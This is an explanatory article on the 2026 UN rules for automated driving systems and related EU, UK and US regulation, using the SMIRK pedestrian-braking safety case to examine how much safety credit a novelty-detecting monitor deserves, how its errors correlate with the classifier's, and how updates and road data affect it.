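On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. They have six months from formal notification to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late December. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides how much of it to adopt.

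The rules require a safety case, a safety management system (the manufacturer's organisation and procedures for managing risk) and monitoring of vehicles in service. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the working group's Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on these than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also found no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach.

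The overall standard is the safety of a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes this as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would be preferred in advance. A manufacturer could therefore include a novelty detector in its safety case or leave it out, as long as the overall argument is sound.

The UN framework does not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The framework therefore does not apply to Tesla's FSD (Supervised), whose camera monitor NHTSA is investigating.

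The European Union already had its own rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). The manufacturer must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. As adopted in 2022, the regulation gave an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for the whole driving system, and it leaves the manufacturer to work out what that limit implies for a monitor. UN regulations can enter EU law as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal.

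Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (January 2026) invited views on the draft global regulation, including on possible conflicts with US standards. A country that decides it can't adopt the regulation only has to notify the UN forum and give its reasons.

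### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, but Borg and colleagues published a complete one for the machine-learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system with an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this narrow domain, their method required 34 pieces of evidence, such as specifications, datasets and test results.

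SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. Radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. An object detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks the part of the image around the pedestrian, and a high reconstruction error raises an alarm.
4. SMIRK brakes if the autoencoder accepts the object and it passes some simple rules, such as that pedestrians don't fly.

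An alarm from this monitor cancels the braking because of two dangers identified in the hazard analysis. The system may miss a pedestrian, which is the more severe danger, but the driver can still brake. The system may also brake hard for something harmless, which can kill, and the driver has no chance to prevent it.

Borg and colleagues trained SMIRK on three simulated pedestrians and a cylinder. A separate team then tested it on three other pedestrians (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker), a cube and a pyramid. The table shows four of the requirements and the results on this verification data.

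| Requirement | Limit | Object detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

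Without the monitor, SMIRK exceeds the limit on false detections. About half of its 330 false detections were pyramids, and the monitor rejected all of them. But the monitor also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

Of the 2,762 misses the monitor added, 2,546 involved the construction worker, the only figure in the male pedestrian group. The object detector alone had missed him in just 54 images. The autoencoder was trained on people in casual and business dress, so it probably flagged his work clothes as novel. The novelty alarm was arguably correct, but it should not have cancelled the braking.

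The limit in the last row is also looser than the written requirement. The requirement allows a pedestrian to go undetected in more than one of five frames in at most 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its monitor has a rate of 2.3%, so it meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

Borg and colleagues report other weaknesses. The monitor could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. The simulator's scenes hardly vary and contain only what somebody adds, and all the pedestrians share one radar signature. SMIRK braked in all 25 full-system tests with pedestrians but still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres away.

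The evidence on novel objects is also limited, because the verification data contain only 40 scenarios with them. Even a perfect result would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 7%, and only for cubes and pyramids. SMIRK shows how to organise a safety case that includes a monitor, but its figures provide almost no evidence about detecting sofas or horse-drawn carriages on real roads.

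### When classifier and monitor fail together

Suppose a car encounters 1,000 novel objects. Its classifier confidently mislabels 100 of them, and its monitor misses 100. If the two kinds of error are independent, the monitor misses about 10 of the mislabelled objects, so about 1% of all the novel objects are both mislabelled and missed. If the monitor misses exactly the objects that the classifier mislabels, that share is 10%.

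In general,

unprotected share = P(classifier confidently wrong) × P(monitor misses | classifier confidently wrong).

If the classifier and the monitor each err on 10% of objects, the probability that both err on the same object is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is 1% if the errors are uncorrelated and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The monitor's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, so the manufacturer can't use it to determine the correlation. The manufacturer has to measure the monitor's miss rate on the objects that the classifier confidently mislabels.

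The EU's indicative limit is one death per 10 million hours. If a car meets a novel object every 139 hours, as in the earlier example, and 1% of these encounters are unprotected, it has one unprotected encounter every 13,900 hours. To stay within the limit, no more than about one in 720 unprotected encounters could be fatal. If 10% are unprotected, no more than about one in 7,200 could be fatal. At either maximum rate, deaths involving novel objects would use up the whole allowance.

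A monitor that uses the classifier's own confidence tends towards the 10% case. If "confidently wrong" means that softmax confidence is above the monitor's threshold, the monitor misses every such object by definition. Other scores from the same network can catch some of these objects, but they are computed from the same learned features, so they can also miss the horse-drawn carriage.

A separately trained monitor can make different mistakes from the object detector. In SMIRK, the object detector mistook pyramids for pedestrians, and the autoencoder rejected them. But the monitor's own mistakes can do harm, as when the object detector correctly identified the construction worker and the monitor overruled it. Both networks depend on the same camera, so glare or dirt on the lens can affect both at once.

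Class-free obstacle detection uses lidar or stereo cameras to detect whether something is in the way without classifying it. It protects against hitting a sofa that the camera network labels "road", but it helps less with the carriage or a flooded road, and it can make the car brake for a plastic bag.

Separate sensors share fewer weaknesses, but bad weather can affect all of them. In this invented example, camera and lidar errors are independent within each kind of weather:

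| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 5.8% | 2.3% |

The true combined miss rate is four times the 0.58% obtained by multiplying the two sensors' overall miss rates, because both sensors do badly in heavy rain. A car that doesn't drive in heavy rain would have a combined miss rate of 0.1%, so a narrower operational design domain can help as much as a better sensor.

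For conventional systems, ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict safety requirement between two components only if they show that the components are sufficiently independent. An amendment to the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), has manufacturers describe how a system responds to failures, for example through redundancy or a diversity of systems. Two camera networks trained on the same images provide redundancy but not much diversity.

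### Whether the monitor should count

Engineers disagree about how much safety credit to give a novelty detector, meaning how far they may lower the estimate of risk in a safety case because the system includes one.

Some researchers support giving the detector credit. Mohseni and colleagues propose runtime error detection as a practical way to put a car into a safe state when a network fails. Henriksson and colleagues tested how many pixels a monitor must reject to keep segmentation errors low, and they want such results to support safety arguments. They add that their example limits apply to the network alone and that a full perception system would need stricter ones. SMIRK's safety case credits its monitor directly, since the system meets its limit on false detections only with the monitor switched on.

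Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) are more cautious. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey they wrote with engineers from several German carmakers and suppliers, calls OOD detection extremely important for safety, but notes that most safety mechanisms address only one weakness of a network, so a full safety argument will often need several mechanisms. It also left open whether the promising methods of the time would work for segmentation and object detection. Road benchmarks have improved a lot since then, but they still don't report how often a monitor misses the objects that the network is most confident about.

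On the strictest view, a novelty detector should be used only to select recordings for new training data and as defence in depth, an extra layer that might help but that the manufacturer can't rely on in the safety case. The manufacturer would have to show that the car is safe enough with the detector switched off. Approval would then not depend on the detector's uncertain miss rate, but manufacturers would have less reason to build a better detector.

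A reasonable middle course is to give a monitor credit only for the kinds of failure it has been tested on. A confidence threshold might get some credit for blurred images, if tests show that confidence falls on them, but it should get none for confident mistakes. For a separately trained monitor, the calculation could use the highest miss rate on confident mistakes that is consistent with the test data. If the tests show that this rate is below 60%, the calculation would reduce a 10% unprotected share to 6%, not to 1%.

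A monitor that is given no credit can still cause harm if it can make the car brake or, as in SMIRK, stop it from braking, so it needs its own hazard analysis.

### After an update

A software update can weaken a monitor without changing any predicted label. Suppose a classifier gives a sofa the logits 5, 3 and 1 for car, truck and pedestrian. Its softmax confidence is 0.87, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 flags it. Developers then retrain the network, and all of its logits become 1.5 times as large. The sofa's confidence rises to 0.95, and the monitor accepts it. An accuracy test would not reveal the change, because the order of the classes stays the same.

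Each new version of the network therefore needs a new severity ranking and new tests of the monitor's threshold and of how often the monitor misses the network's confident mistakes. If the safety case also relies on lidar, engineers have to check again how often the monitor and the lidar fail on the same objects.

This fits how the industry handles learning in regulated systems. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these systems don't learn continuously on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156.

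*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an early plan for a future version of SMIRK that would adapt to each car by retraining its networks every night and share the changes with the rest of the fleet. Under the approach above, every night would produce a new version to assess. Automated tests could do part of that work, but they could not supply a new set of novel objects every day.

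### Reports from the road

Approval also depends on what happens after the cars go into service. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes a process for approving automated vehicles. One stage uses data from the road to check the assumptions in the safety case and identify where the manufacturer has to act. The UN rules also require monitoring and reporting, and the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) contains report templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences".

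Crash reports alone give little information about how well a novelty detector works. If the detector misses a sofa and the car happens to pass beside it, nothing prompts a report because there is no crash and no alarm. To count such misses, the manufacturer needs a second source of information, such as lidar recordings of solid objects in the car's path.

Suppose a safety case assumes that a camera monitor misses at most 10% of such objects. After some months, lidar has confirmed 400 of them, of which the monitor missed 60, or 15%. If the encounters are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 19%, so the assumption is very probably wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. The manufacturer could then restrict where the cars drive, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood, until it has fixed the monitor or revised the safety case.

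It is less clear whether a manufacturer would have to report such a finding to the authorities. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on the draft UN guidance, would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports this. This would keep minor faults out of the reports. But severity is hard to judge when a monitor has missed 60 objects without a crash, and a manufacturer and a regulator might reasonably disagree about it.

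In the United States, NHTSA requires crash reports for automated systems and for Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision. In 2026 the agency applied to renew these requirements in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information (NHTSA, 2026). Such reports can start an investigation, as they did with Tesla's camera monitor.

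The UN rules may become more specific. The working group will begin its next phase with a session on 7–11 December 2026, and the agenda includes safety-case provisions and in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.
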